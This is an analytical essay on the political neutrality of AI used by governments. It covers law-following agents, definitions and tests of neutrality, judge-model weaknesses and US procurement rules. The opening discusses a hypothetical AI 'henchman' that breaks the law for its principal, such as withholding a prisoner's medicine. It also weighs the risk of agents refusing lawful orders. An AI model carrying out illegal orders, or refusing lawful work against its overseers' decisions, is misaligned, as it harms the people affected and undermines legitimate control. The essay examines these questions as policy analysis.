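*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that would break the law for the person or body it works for. The threat of prison or a lawsuit can deter human officials from breaking the law, but it doesn't deter an AI agent. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden for damages.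 If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only a "person", the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state itself may be immune. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in more ordinary work, where an agent cancels a licence without legal grounds and nobody can show that any officer made the decision.

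O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would carry out a government's programme but refuse an order to commit a crime. They also propose that the law bar any agent from high-stakes government work unless it has demonstrated that it behaves this way.

A machine that can refuse orders seems to take power away from the people whom voters elected. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge several forms of this problem. The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and an AI agent that refused to follow one would be overruling the president. Many questions about executive power never reach a court, so the agent couldn't simply predict how judges would rule. When judges do rule, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government agent at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues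 suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A minister can also work around one official who wrongly refuses a lawful order, but if every copy of a model refuses it, a whole department may stop.

Part of the objection is easy to answer, because elected officials have no lawful power to order a crime. An agent that refuses to commit one therefore takes away no power that voters gave them. An elected legislature also made most of the laws in question. Cases where the law is unclear are harder. A sensible rule would have the agent refuse only clear violations of serious laws, such as killing a rival candidate or altering vote counts. In doubtful cases, it would explain the doubt, refer the question to a human lawyer and follow the lawyer's decision. Elected officials and their lawyers would then keep control of nearly every disputed question.

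If government AI refuses only clearly criminal orders, an aspiring autocrat could proceed by small steps that are legally doubtful but not clearly criminal, and have a compliant lawyer approve each one. A stricter rule would block more of these steps, but also more lawful orders. Requiring approval from someone outside the leader's control, such as a judge, would help with the most serious actions but would be too slow for most work.

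Developers may also be unable to build AI that reliably follows the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that research on model behaviour undermines the assumption that legal compliance can be made to last. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail. Until those methods improve, a government that wants illegal orders to be refused needs people in the chain of command who can refuse them, even if its models are supposed to follow the law.

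### Hidden, supplier-chosen and disclosed outlooks

All five arguments apply to a hidden outlook, and most apply more strongly than they do to an open one. Leaders can't allow for a slant they don't know about, and citizens can't challenge it. An incoming government may inherit it without realising. Professional standards are worthless if nobody can see whether they are applied, and secret loyalty is the hardest kind to guard against.

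The arguments about accuracy, equal treatment and professional standards apply fully to an outlook that a supplier chose. A missing fact or an unfair score does the same harm whoever caused it. The swap test needs a small change, because a supplier's outlook does not depend on who wins elections. People who are content with a supplier's values can ask whether they would accept a rule that let an equally influential supplier build in the opposite values. The danger of concentrated power also remains if the supplier could make the model loyal to the supplier.

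O'Keefe and colleagues point to early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, which led to widespread concern that AI products reflected the liberal views of the companies' employees. They argue that law is a more legitimate constraint than values a developer picks, because elected bodies make laws and courts can settle disputes about their meaning. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the rules for people who act on others' behalf. Under those rules, an agent owes loyalty to its principal except where that would break the law, so a developer who imposes its own definition of harmlessness interferes with that loyalty.

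The arguments mostly fail against an outlook that is disclosed and limited. Suppose a ministry publishes a system prompt that tells a drafting assistant to argue the government's case, uses the assistant only for speeches and press releases, and deletes the prompt when the government changes. Ministers still get their analysis elsewhere, the assistant has no role in citizens' cases and no power to arrest anyone, and most people would let their opponents have one too. Britain already allows ministers to employ special advisers, political staff who are exempt from the civil service's duty of impartiality.

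Limits on government AI matter more than disclosure of its political outlook. If a government announced that its police and military models were loyal to the ruling party, the public would know about the danger but still face it. If someone's benefit claim fails because a model was built to disfavour people like them, disclosure gives them only the chance to complain.

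## What neutrality could mean and how it is tested

Most people who oppose giving government AI a political outlook want a neutral model instead. An agency that orders one has to define "neutral", because people use the word in at least seven ways, and a model can be neutral in one sense but slanted in another.

### Seven meanings of neutrality

A model can be neutral by declining to state a view of its own, or by giving each side equal text and prominence. It can treat mirrored prompts alike, doing a task equally well whichever side the request favours. It can follow the evidence even when that helps one side. It can give answers that people of all parties judge fair. It can show role neutrality, serving every lawful government with equal competence. Or its supplier can disclose whatever outlook remains, so that readers can allow for it.

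Two questions about vaccination show where these meanings conflict. The first is whether the measles vaccine causes autism. This is a question of fact, and large studies in several countries have found no link. The second is whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children, which is mainly a question of values because people who agree on all the medical facts can still disagree about how to weigh parents' freedom against other children's safety.

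| Meaning | Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Should schools turn away unvaccinated children? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | Gives no answer. | Explains the issue and recommends nothing. |
| Equal space | Spends half the answer on each side. | Spends half the answer on each side. |
| Mirrored prompts alike | Writes leaflets for and against the link, or declines both. | Writes equally good speeches for and against. |
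| Following the evidence | Says that studies have found no link. | Reports what exclusion does to vaccination rates, and says the rest depends on values. |
| Judged fair by all parties | Looks for wording that believers in the link will also accept. | States each case as its supporters would. |
| Role neutrality | Gives every health minister the same finding. | Drafts the rule for one government and its repeal for the next, equally well. |
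| Disclosure | Comes with a list of the health bodies it relies on. | Comes with figures on how it treats each side. |

One model could satisfy nearly all of these rules on the school question, but not on autism. A health official who read half a page for the link and half a page against it would reasonably conclude that researchers are divided, which is false. A model that follows the evidence gives the claim a sentence or two and explains why it failed, so it can't also give both sides equal space.

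Treating mirrored prompts alike also conflicts with the evidence here, though less sharply. A model that writes the accurate leaflet and declines the false one has a good reason to treat the two requests differently, but it would still lose marks on a mirrored test. Such tests therefore work best on questions of value, or on questions of fact where researchers disagree.

Nor can people of all parties settle the matter, since those who believe in the link will call an accurate answer slanted.

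Role neutrality covers a case the other meanings leave out, in which the minister believes in the link. A good official tells the minister that the studies found no link, then carries out whatever lawful policy the minister chooses. Following the evidence gives the official a standard for that advice. For most government work, then, an agency should want a model that follows the evidence where it can settle a question, treats both sides' requests alike where the answer depends on values, and does so under every government. Equal space is a poor substitute, since even a dispute about values doesn't always have two sides.

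### Why full neutrality is out of reach

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* is a 2025 position paper by Jillian Fisher, who also led the city budget experiment, and eleven co-authors. They give several reasons for the title. Committing to neutrality means committing to values such as tolerance and civility, which favours some viewpoints over others. No point between left and right is neutral, because moderates hold political positions too. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a model was fully neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

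Training makes neutrality harder to achieve, because people with opinions write the text a model learns from and rate its answers. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular official a slanted answer.

These reasons count more against some meanings of neutrality than others. The point about moderates defeats the idea that a model becomes neutral by taking the midpoint between opposing positions, since a model that always recommended the midpoint between two tax plans would favour parties of the centre. Role neutrality and equal treatment of mirrored prompts need no midpoint, because they compare how well a model serves each side. Random variation is a problem for all seven meanings, though an agency can measure it.

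The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Following Joseph Raz, it treats neutrality as a matter of degree and proposes eight ways to get closer to it.

| Technique | Applies to | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | The model declines the question. | Users lose information they may need. |
| Avoidance | One answer | It gives related facts without answering. | Users get frustrated, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement. |
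| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | It presents all reasonable views. | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims can look strong. |
| Output transparency | One answer | It labels a slanted answer as slanted. | The answer can still persuade. |
| Uniform neutrality | A whole system | It answers alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns. | It can't adapt to what a user needs. |
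| Reflective neutrality | A whole system | It mirrors the user's own leaning. | It reinforces the user's bias. |
| System transparency | A whole system | The developer publishes the system's known biases. | The biases remain. |
| Neutrality through diversity | The market | Users choose among models with different leanings. | Answers conflict, and most current models lean the same way. |

In budget work, avoidance can seem to favour the status quo. If someone asks a model what share of spending should go to schools, it might reply that the current share is 30%. Even if that is true, a reader could take it as support for leaving the share unchanged.

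Reflective neutrality would be a mistake in government analysis. A model that repeated a ministry's own assumptions would leave it no better informed, and the model's answers would change to match the views of each new minister. Uniform neutrality suits public services much better, because citizens who ask the same question about a benefit should get the same answer.

Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) criticise uniform treatment in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, arguing that there is no neutral default on questions of social identity. If a model helps to interpret a child's behaviour and ignores the child's gender, it may misread signs of autism or attention disorders, as human experts have done for decades. This is a good objection to ignoring every difference between people, but it is compatible with a rule that only relevant differences should count. In medicine, evidence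 can often show which differences are relevant. The rule would still exclude a benefits applicant's party membership, which is irrelevant to the application.

Hagendorff objects that giving fringe claims equal weight makes a model less honest. This objection applies to neutrality defined as equal space for every view, but not to a model that follows the evidence.

A small experiment in Fisher's paper shows how presenting every view can go too far. The researchers turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of them and avoided another 17%, while GPT-4o answered 65% directly. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. But the declaration forbids slavery and torture, and few people would call a model neutral for presenting both sides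 on whether to allow them.

The paper's most practical idea for purchasers is a "political nutrition label". It would break down a system's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and describe their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries and languages. The paper leaves open who would write the labels.

### Why political questionnaires mislead

The earliest tests gave models questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass Test. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues published an influential criticism of this method, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they showed that models' answers to such questionnaires are highly sensitive to paraphrasing. A person who supports a wealth tax will usually still support it when an interviewer rewords the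 question. If a model's answer changes with the wording, its score partly reflects the tester's choice of words.

Questionnaires also force models to pick a side, which officials seldom ask them to do. Officials want memos and summaries, and a model that favours one side on a questionnaire can still write balanced text, just as a model with even-handed answers can write slanted text.

The test itself also affects models' answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher barely changed their political answers, which suggests that they were already answering as if to a researcher. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right when the asker identified as a conservative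 Republican. That pattern is consistent with a habit of accommodating the asker, but not with a fixed conviction.

A questionnaire can still be an easy way to notice that a model has changed. If its answers to identically worded questions shift sharply after a supplier updates it, the change deserves a closer look. Some newer tests, such as the one in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), use real political decisions instead of the statements that experts write for questionnaires. Votes on actual bills are closer to government work, but the model still has to give a position rather than complete a piece of work.

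### How developers test their own models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses paired prompts, such as a request about Democratic healthcare policies and a matching request about Republican ones. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. It would mark a model down for writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. It separately records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the model refuses.

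Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as too small to matter. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Refusals must be counted separately because otherwise a model that declined both requests in every pair would appear perfectly even-handed. The test covers mostly American politics and only single replies to short prompts.

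The larger problem for an agency that builds its own tools on Claude is that the published score does not describe the configuration it would be using. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its public chat service, which tells the model to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Organisations that build their own tools don't have to use that prompt and can configure the model to reflect other values.

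OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

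These five versions of a question are not true mirror images. On immigration, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative version asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Differences in the quality of the answers may therefore come from the questions. The test is also in American English and leaves out web search, which many government tools depend on.

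OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That number is hard to interpret because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

Both companies chose the definition, wrote the questions and had their own model grade the results, so each had many opportunities to favour itself unintentionally. Anthropic's test still placed two competitors' models slightly above the company's own. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, which matters more because outsiders have since rerun the test.

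### What readers perceive

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers, shown in pairs without the models' names. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab reports that respondents found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

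The advantage of this method is that neither a developer nor a model decides what counts as fair. It also measures whether people see a model as slanted, which matters to a government because citizens may stop using a public chatbot they think is slanted. Its weakness is that readers can favour vague answers. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), models told to be neutral expressed more ambivalence, and users then found them more neutral. Ambivalence is reasonable on the topics in this study, which mostly involve trade-offs between values, but it would be a fault on a settled question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

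Google's models also came out best in Anthropic's test and presented both sides most often in the Washington Post's. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than a high score on any one of them, but the tests covered particular versions of Gemini, so the results are weak evidence about later ones.

### Independent tests in 2026

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, built a stricter test. It asks models to praise and criticise each subject in 50 pairs that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Someone who read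 only one of these answers would not see a slant.

The test scores consistent framing and helpfulness separately, because a model can do well on one at the expense of the other. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but is unhelpful, while one that adopts whatever slant the request contains is helpful but frames the two sides inconsistently. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistent framing and 76% for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%. On Anthropic's easier test, Phan and colleagues found both models even-handed about 90% of the time. When they gave Claude Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its framing became more consistent, but its helpfulness fell by about as much.

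Low scores on framing should be interpreted with some caution, because Obama and Reagan governed at different times and did different things, so honest accounts of the two should differ. The test works better for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models in 16 languages. The models wrote for and against positions on 14 topics, and a judge model graded 12,318 pairs of responses. The judge rated 85.5% of the pairs even-handed. The rate was above 82% on eleven topics but 60 to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, the three topics on which every model did worst. Rates by model ranged from 69% for Cohere's Aya to nearly 100% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 81%.

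When a pair was uneven, the model was 11.5 times as likely to have given more help to the supporting side as to the opposing side. On the three worst topics, the supporting side argued for gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which looks like a lean to the left. But models also added more caveats whenever they argued against something, and the topics included security measures and military operations. Part of the pattern may therefore be a general reluctance to argue against things. Testers could separate the two explanations by reversing the question and requesting essays for and against border controls.

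The same researchers measured how the language of a request affects supposedly neutral text. For each model, language and topic, they collected supporting, opposing and neutral passages, and used software to measure where the neutral ones fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where neutral text fell, and the choice of model for only 12%. No language was consistently more conservative across topics, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the effect may come from the particular words chosen.

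Only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% was between answers the same model gave, in the same language, to differently worded requests on the same topic. Two officials who phrase a request differently may therefore get text with different slants, and a test that uses one wording per topic misses most of the variation.

### When models grade models

Nearly all these tests use a model as the judge, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the known weaknesses of such judges. A judge may give different grades to the same text, react to small changes in its instructions, use reasoning that nobody can inspect, and prefer answers from its own family of models.

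Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Judges can also differ a lot in strictness. On the same 2,419 pairs, Amayuelas and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2%. They examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. In these cases, the model under test had typically done what one side asked, but for the other side it had rebutted the arguments it was meant to make or buried them in disclaimers. GPT-5.4-mini counted any substantial text as help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the same leniency in GPT-5. An official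 preparing a minister's speech would notice this kind of failure at once, because the minister couldn't use a draft that rebutted the position it was meant to support.

Judge models also differ in how much they favour their own answers. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than other judges did, whereas Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no such bias. Judges may also misplace the political centre. When *PoliticsBench* gave three judge models a deliberately balanced answer, they did not place it exactly in the middle, and their centre was skewed to the left.

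Some testers reduce these problems by using several judges. *Polistemics* (2026) tests models as sources of information about politics and elections. Its three judges come from model families other than those under test. They answer yes-or-no questions, and the majority verdict is used. This removes self-preference but not a bias that the judges share. To address shared bias, testers need people from different parties to grade a sample, and few of these studies did so on a meaningful scale.

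### How an average can hide unfairness

A common way to score mirrored prompts is to grade both answers in each pair and take the difference. Suppose an agency tests ten topics, with grades from 0 to 100. On five topics, the answer for the left gets 80 and the answer for the right gets 60, a difference of +20. On the other five, the grades are reversed, for a difference of −20. The average difference is (5 × 20 − 5 × 20) ÷ 10 = 0, so the model passes even though it was unfair on every topic. The agency can detect this by ignoring the signs, which gives an average difference of (10 × 20) ÷ 10 = 20.

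The signed average is still useful because it shows whether a model favours one side overall. The average size, ignoring signs, shows how unevenly the model treats people on a typical topic. An agency needs both, along with the result for each topic.

The average size has its own weakness, because chance alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose a model is perfectly fair, but the grade for any single answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two such grades has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and its average size is about 11. An agency that ran each prompt once could mistake this for bias. If it runs each prompt 25 times and averages the grades, chance contributes only about 2 points, and a real difference of 20 is easy to detect.

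A percentage score also doesn't show how failures are spread across topics. A model that scores 95% on Anthropic's test has failed about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. The test averages nine pairs per topic, so those failures could be scattered harmlessly or could include every pair on seven topics. The results by topic from Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that failures do cluster.

Changing a model can also redistribute its faults without changing the total much. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and had them judge the sentiment of texts on 30 topics. The personas made performance worse on some topics and less so on others, with no consistent direction. The sample was small, but a supplier that adjusted a model to improve its average could easily have the same effect.

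One remedy is to combine topic scores so that a low one counts more heavily. *Polistemics* uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A model that scores 90 on four topics and 10 on a fifth has an ordinary average of 74 but a geometric mean of 58. It would be simpler to set a minimum score for every topic, so that a high score on transport can't make up for a low one on asylum.

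### What a test for government work would need

Chat questions poorly represent an official's work, so a better test would use realistic files. An agency could assemble documents about a proposed law that contain ten important facts, five supporting the law and five opposing it, and ask the model for a one-page memo. Counting how many facts from each side the memo includes takes little political judgement. If it includes four of the supporting facts and two of the opposing ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. One memo proves nothing, but a neutral model's gap should average close to zero over many files on a topic, provided that specialists from different parties agreed beforehand that the facts were equally important.

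To test drafting, the agency could ask the model for a minister's speech in favour of a bill and another for its repeal, then have specialists grade both without knowing which government had ordered them. In some runs, the agency could also tell the model which party the minister belongs to, to check whether the drafts change to suit the minister.

For case files, testers would instead copy a grant or permit application and change one detail that suggests the applicant's politics, such as whether they had volunteered for a trade union or a gun club. Any consistent difference between the two versions' scores would be evidence of political bias, because that detail is legally irrelevant.

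Abboud and colleagues' method of swapping countries is a good one to copy for defence work. They set their scenarios in the future and invented place names, so that no model could match the scenarios to real events. They also used pairs of fictional countries to measure how much models' answers vary when politics can't be the reason. A defence ministry would add its own report formats and ask about intentions and options as well as law.

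The test must also cover every language in which officials or citizens will use the system, and report results separately for each topic in each language. A foreign ministry that tested only in English could miss a slant in the system's Arabic summaries. Testers should run the system as the agency will, with the same system prompt, documents and search tools.

These tests have to be repeated whenever the supplier updates the model or anyone changes the instructions or the document collection. With 200 mirrored pairs and 25 runs of each prompt, one round produces 10,000 answers per language, which is more than people can grade. Model judges could grade the answers first, with human graders from different parties checking a random sample and every case on which the judges disagree.

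Some of the test prompts should stay secret, because a supplier that knows the test can train a model to do well on similar prompts and change little else. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts designed to make it politically consistent. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading model they tried. That model probably did become fairer, since Anthropic's prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. An agency can publish its method and its results by topic, keep the test files confidential, and let an auditor who answers to parliament rather than the minister inspect them.

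## The United States rule on ideological neutrality in purchased AI

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of buying a language model. The rule began as an executive order in July 2025, and officials have since added a budget office memorandum, contract clauses and separate instructions for military and intelligence agencies. These texts differ on whether a model may have an unintended political slant and on whether a supplier may sell a slanted model after disclosing the slant.

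### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

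The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

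The order justifies the rule with three incidents, without naming the companies involved. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The Viking pictures were factually wrong, and the refusal fails a test that repeats a request with only the race changed, so both would count as tilts under almost any definition. The third answer reflects a strange ranking of values, which could not be corrected by pointing to facts.

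### What suppliers must hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Its director supplied them on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline, in memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things whenever they buy a language model:

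- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

The large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for an enhanced set of information. This covers system prompts, content filters and steps the developer took to keep answers factual. It also includes the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and any changes a reseller made to someone else's model. Agencies can also ask whether a developer altered the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, such as China's or an American state's. Under the rule, agencies should not demand a model's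 weights where they can avoid it.

If a model breaks the principles and the supplier refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract for default. To make this possible, Vought advises agencies to describe the requirements in each contract as material to eligibility and payment. Under the order, a supplier that fails to fix the fault within a reasonable period must also pay the cost of removing the model.

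The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a contract clause for enforcing the rule. The supplier first receives a written notice and must then carry out a correction plan at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

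Vought's memorandum applies to new purchases. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending them. Models under free, open-source licences are exempt, as is AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The order has no end date, so its principles would still apply if the memorandum expired.

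### Military and intelligence systems

M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. By statute, these are systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence work, weapons, the command of forces or other critical military missions. Routine business such as payroll and logistics does not count as a critical mission. The neutrality rule therefore probably covers an assistant that drafts unclassified transportation requirements but not one that ranks targets. Other documents partly cover the exempt systems.

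The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, issued under Secretary Pete Hegseth's name, bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with objectively truthful answers (Department of War, 2026). The stated reason is that DEI and "social ideology" have no place in the department. The strategy also ordered the department's AI office to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion" within 90 days.

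That deadline fell on 9 April 2026, and the department does not appear to have published any such benchmarks. A month earlier, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were looking for an "evaluation harness", a tool for testing suppliers' models as they are released. The department may have written objectivity tests for internal use, but outsiders can't assess them unless they are made public.

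A benchmark for objectivity would be hard to write. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". A benchmark could score forecasts against later events, but not the value judgments in a list of targets. The strategy also leaves little time for testing, because it requires the newest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release and makes that a primary procurement criterion too.

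Intelligence agencies came under a similar rule on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bars the national security agencies from developing or using American AI to "embed ideological bias", a term it does not define. It directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, even where those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

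A company could lose its contracts this way for reasons unrelated to political bias, because the same policies also bar suppliers from having the ability to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum also ordered officials to write a policy for AI in national security systems by early September, consistent with the civilian rules to the extent appropriate. That policy could extend the neutrality principles to classified work.

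The Pentagon's contracting instructions came last. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October from John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The memo supplies three templates: a form for choosing what to request from the supplier, language for solicitations and language for contracts. OMB had given agencies until 11 March to update their purchasing policies. Harper reports that the Pentagon's guidance, like OMB's, depends on documents from suppliers.

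### Unintended and disclosed leans

The order's reach depends largely on the word "intentionally". Few developers set out to give a model a default political lean. Most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models developed one from training on true statements alone, and a developer that sold such a model would not have encoded a partisan judgment on purpose. The order doesn't settle whether a developer who measures a lean and leaves it in place has encoded it intentionally.

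Two other parts of the order could still apply to a political lean that the developer did not intend. The order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which describes the product and not the developer's state of mind, though the ban on "manipulating" responses that follows suggests a deliberate act. The truth-seeking principle does not mention intent. A model that regularly left out well-established findings against one party's policy would violate that principle even if nobody had planned the omissions, but a model that merely preferred one party's values would not.

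Suppliers can get round the ban on deliberate judgments by disclosing them. The order instructs OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Suppose a company sells a model whose published system prompt tells it to favour free-market solutions. The judgment is deliberate, but anyone can read it, so the company has a good argument that it complies. If that argument is right, the order mainly forbids outlooks that are both deliberate and hidden. An agency could reply that the model is still not a neutral tool, and nothing obliges the agency to buy it.

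The phrase "readily accessible to the end user" should limit this defence. A contracting officer who receives a 60-page specification has the disclosure, but the clerk who reads the model's summaries probably never sees it. Under Vought's minimum list, most of the documents go to the agency, and the list does not require an on-screen notice. The city budget experiment suggests that even a notice might not protect the clerk.

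Agencies changed the principles when they turned them into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, published a first draft clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) kept the ban on intentionally encoding judgments in a model but dropped the exception for disclosed ones. The Energy Department dropped the intent requirement. Under its clause, a model's ordinary answers may not consistently help or hurt "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint".

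| Text | Names DEI as an example | Unintended lean on questions of value | Disclosed outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, July 2025 | Yes | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if users can easily find it |
| Vought's memorandum, December 2025 | No | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if users can easily find it |
| Department of War strategy, January 2026 | Yes | Allowed | Barred if it makes answers less truthful |
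| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Yes | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | No | Barred if systematic | Barred unless the user asks for that perspective |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | No | Probably allowed | No exception for disclosure |

The Energy Department's version comes closest to what an official needs, because it covers unintended slant. But read literally, it also forbids a model from disfavouring the view that measles vaccines cause autism, even though truth-seeking requires the model to do so. Limiting the clause to viewpoints that the evidence leaves open would solve this problem.

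The order also does little to stop customers from adding slant themselves. Its ban on encoding judgments applies to developers, and Vought lists customisable system instructions among the useful controls a supplier can offer. An agency could therefore buy a neutral model and slant it with its own hidden system prompt. NSPM-11 covers this case better because it restricts how agencies use AI as well as how they develop it. On paper, an intelligence agency now has a clearer duty not to slant its own models than a civilian department does.

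### Whether the order is neutral itself

The administration argues that developers had built a political agenda into tools that taxpayers fund, and that removing it restores accuracy. The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that distort AI. DEI is only an example, as it is introduced with the words "such as", and the ban applies equally to right-wing dogma.

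One objection to the order is that it singles out one side's ideas, which a neutral rule would not do. Its account of DEI includes things that people of any party might oppose, such as distorting facts about race or sex, but it also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars and parties disagree about how well these concepts explain American life, so an order that treats them as dogma takes a position in that dispute.

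The example can also bring the two principles into conflict. In repeated field experiments, American employers have replied less often to applications with names common among Black Americans than to otherwise identical applications with names common among white Americans. A truth-seeking model asked about hiring has to report this. A cautious supplier might tune the model to avoid the subject, because an official could see the answer as incorporating the concept of systemic racism. A model could equally err in the other direction by attributing every income gap between groups to discrimination. That would go beyond the evidence, and an objection under the order would be justified.

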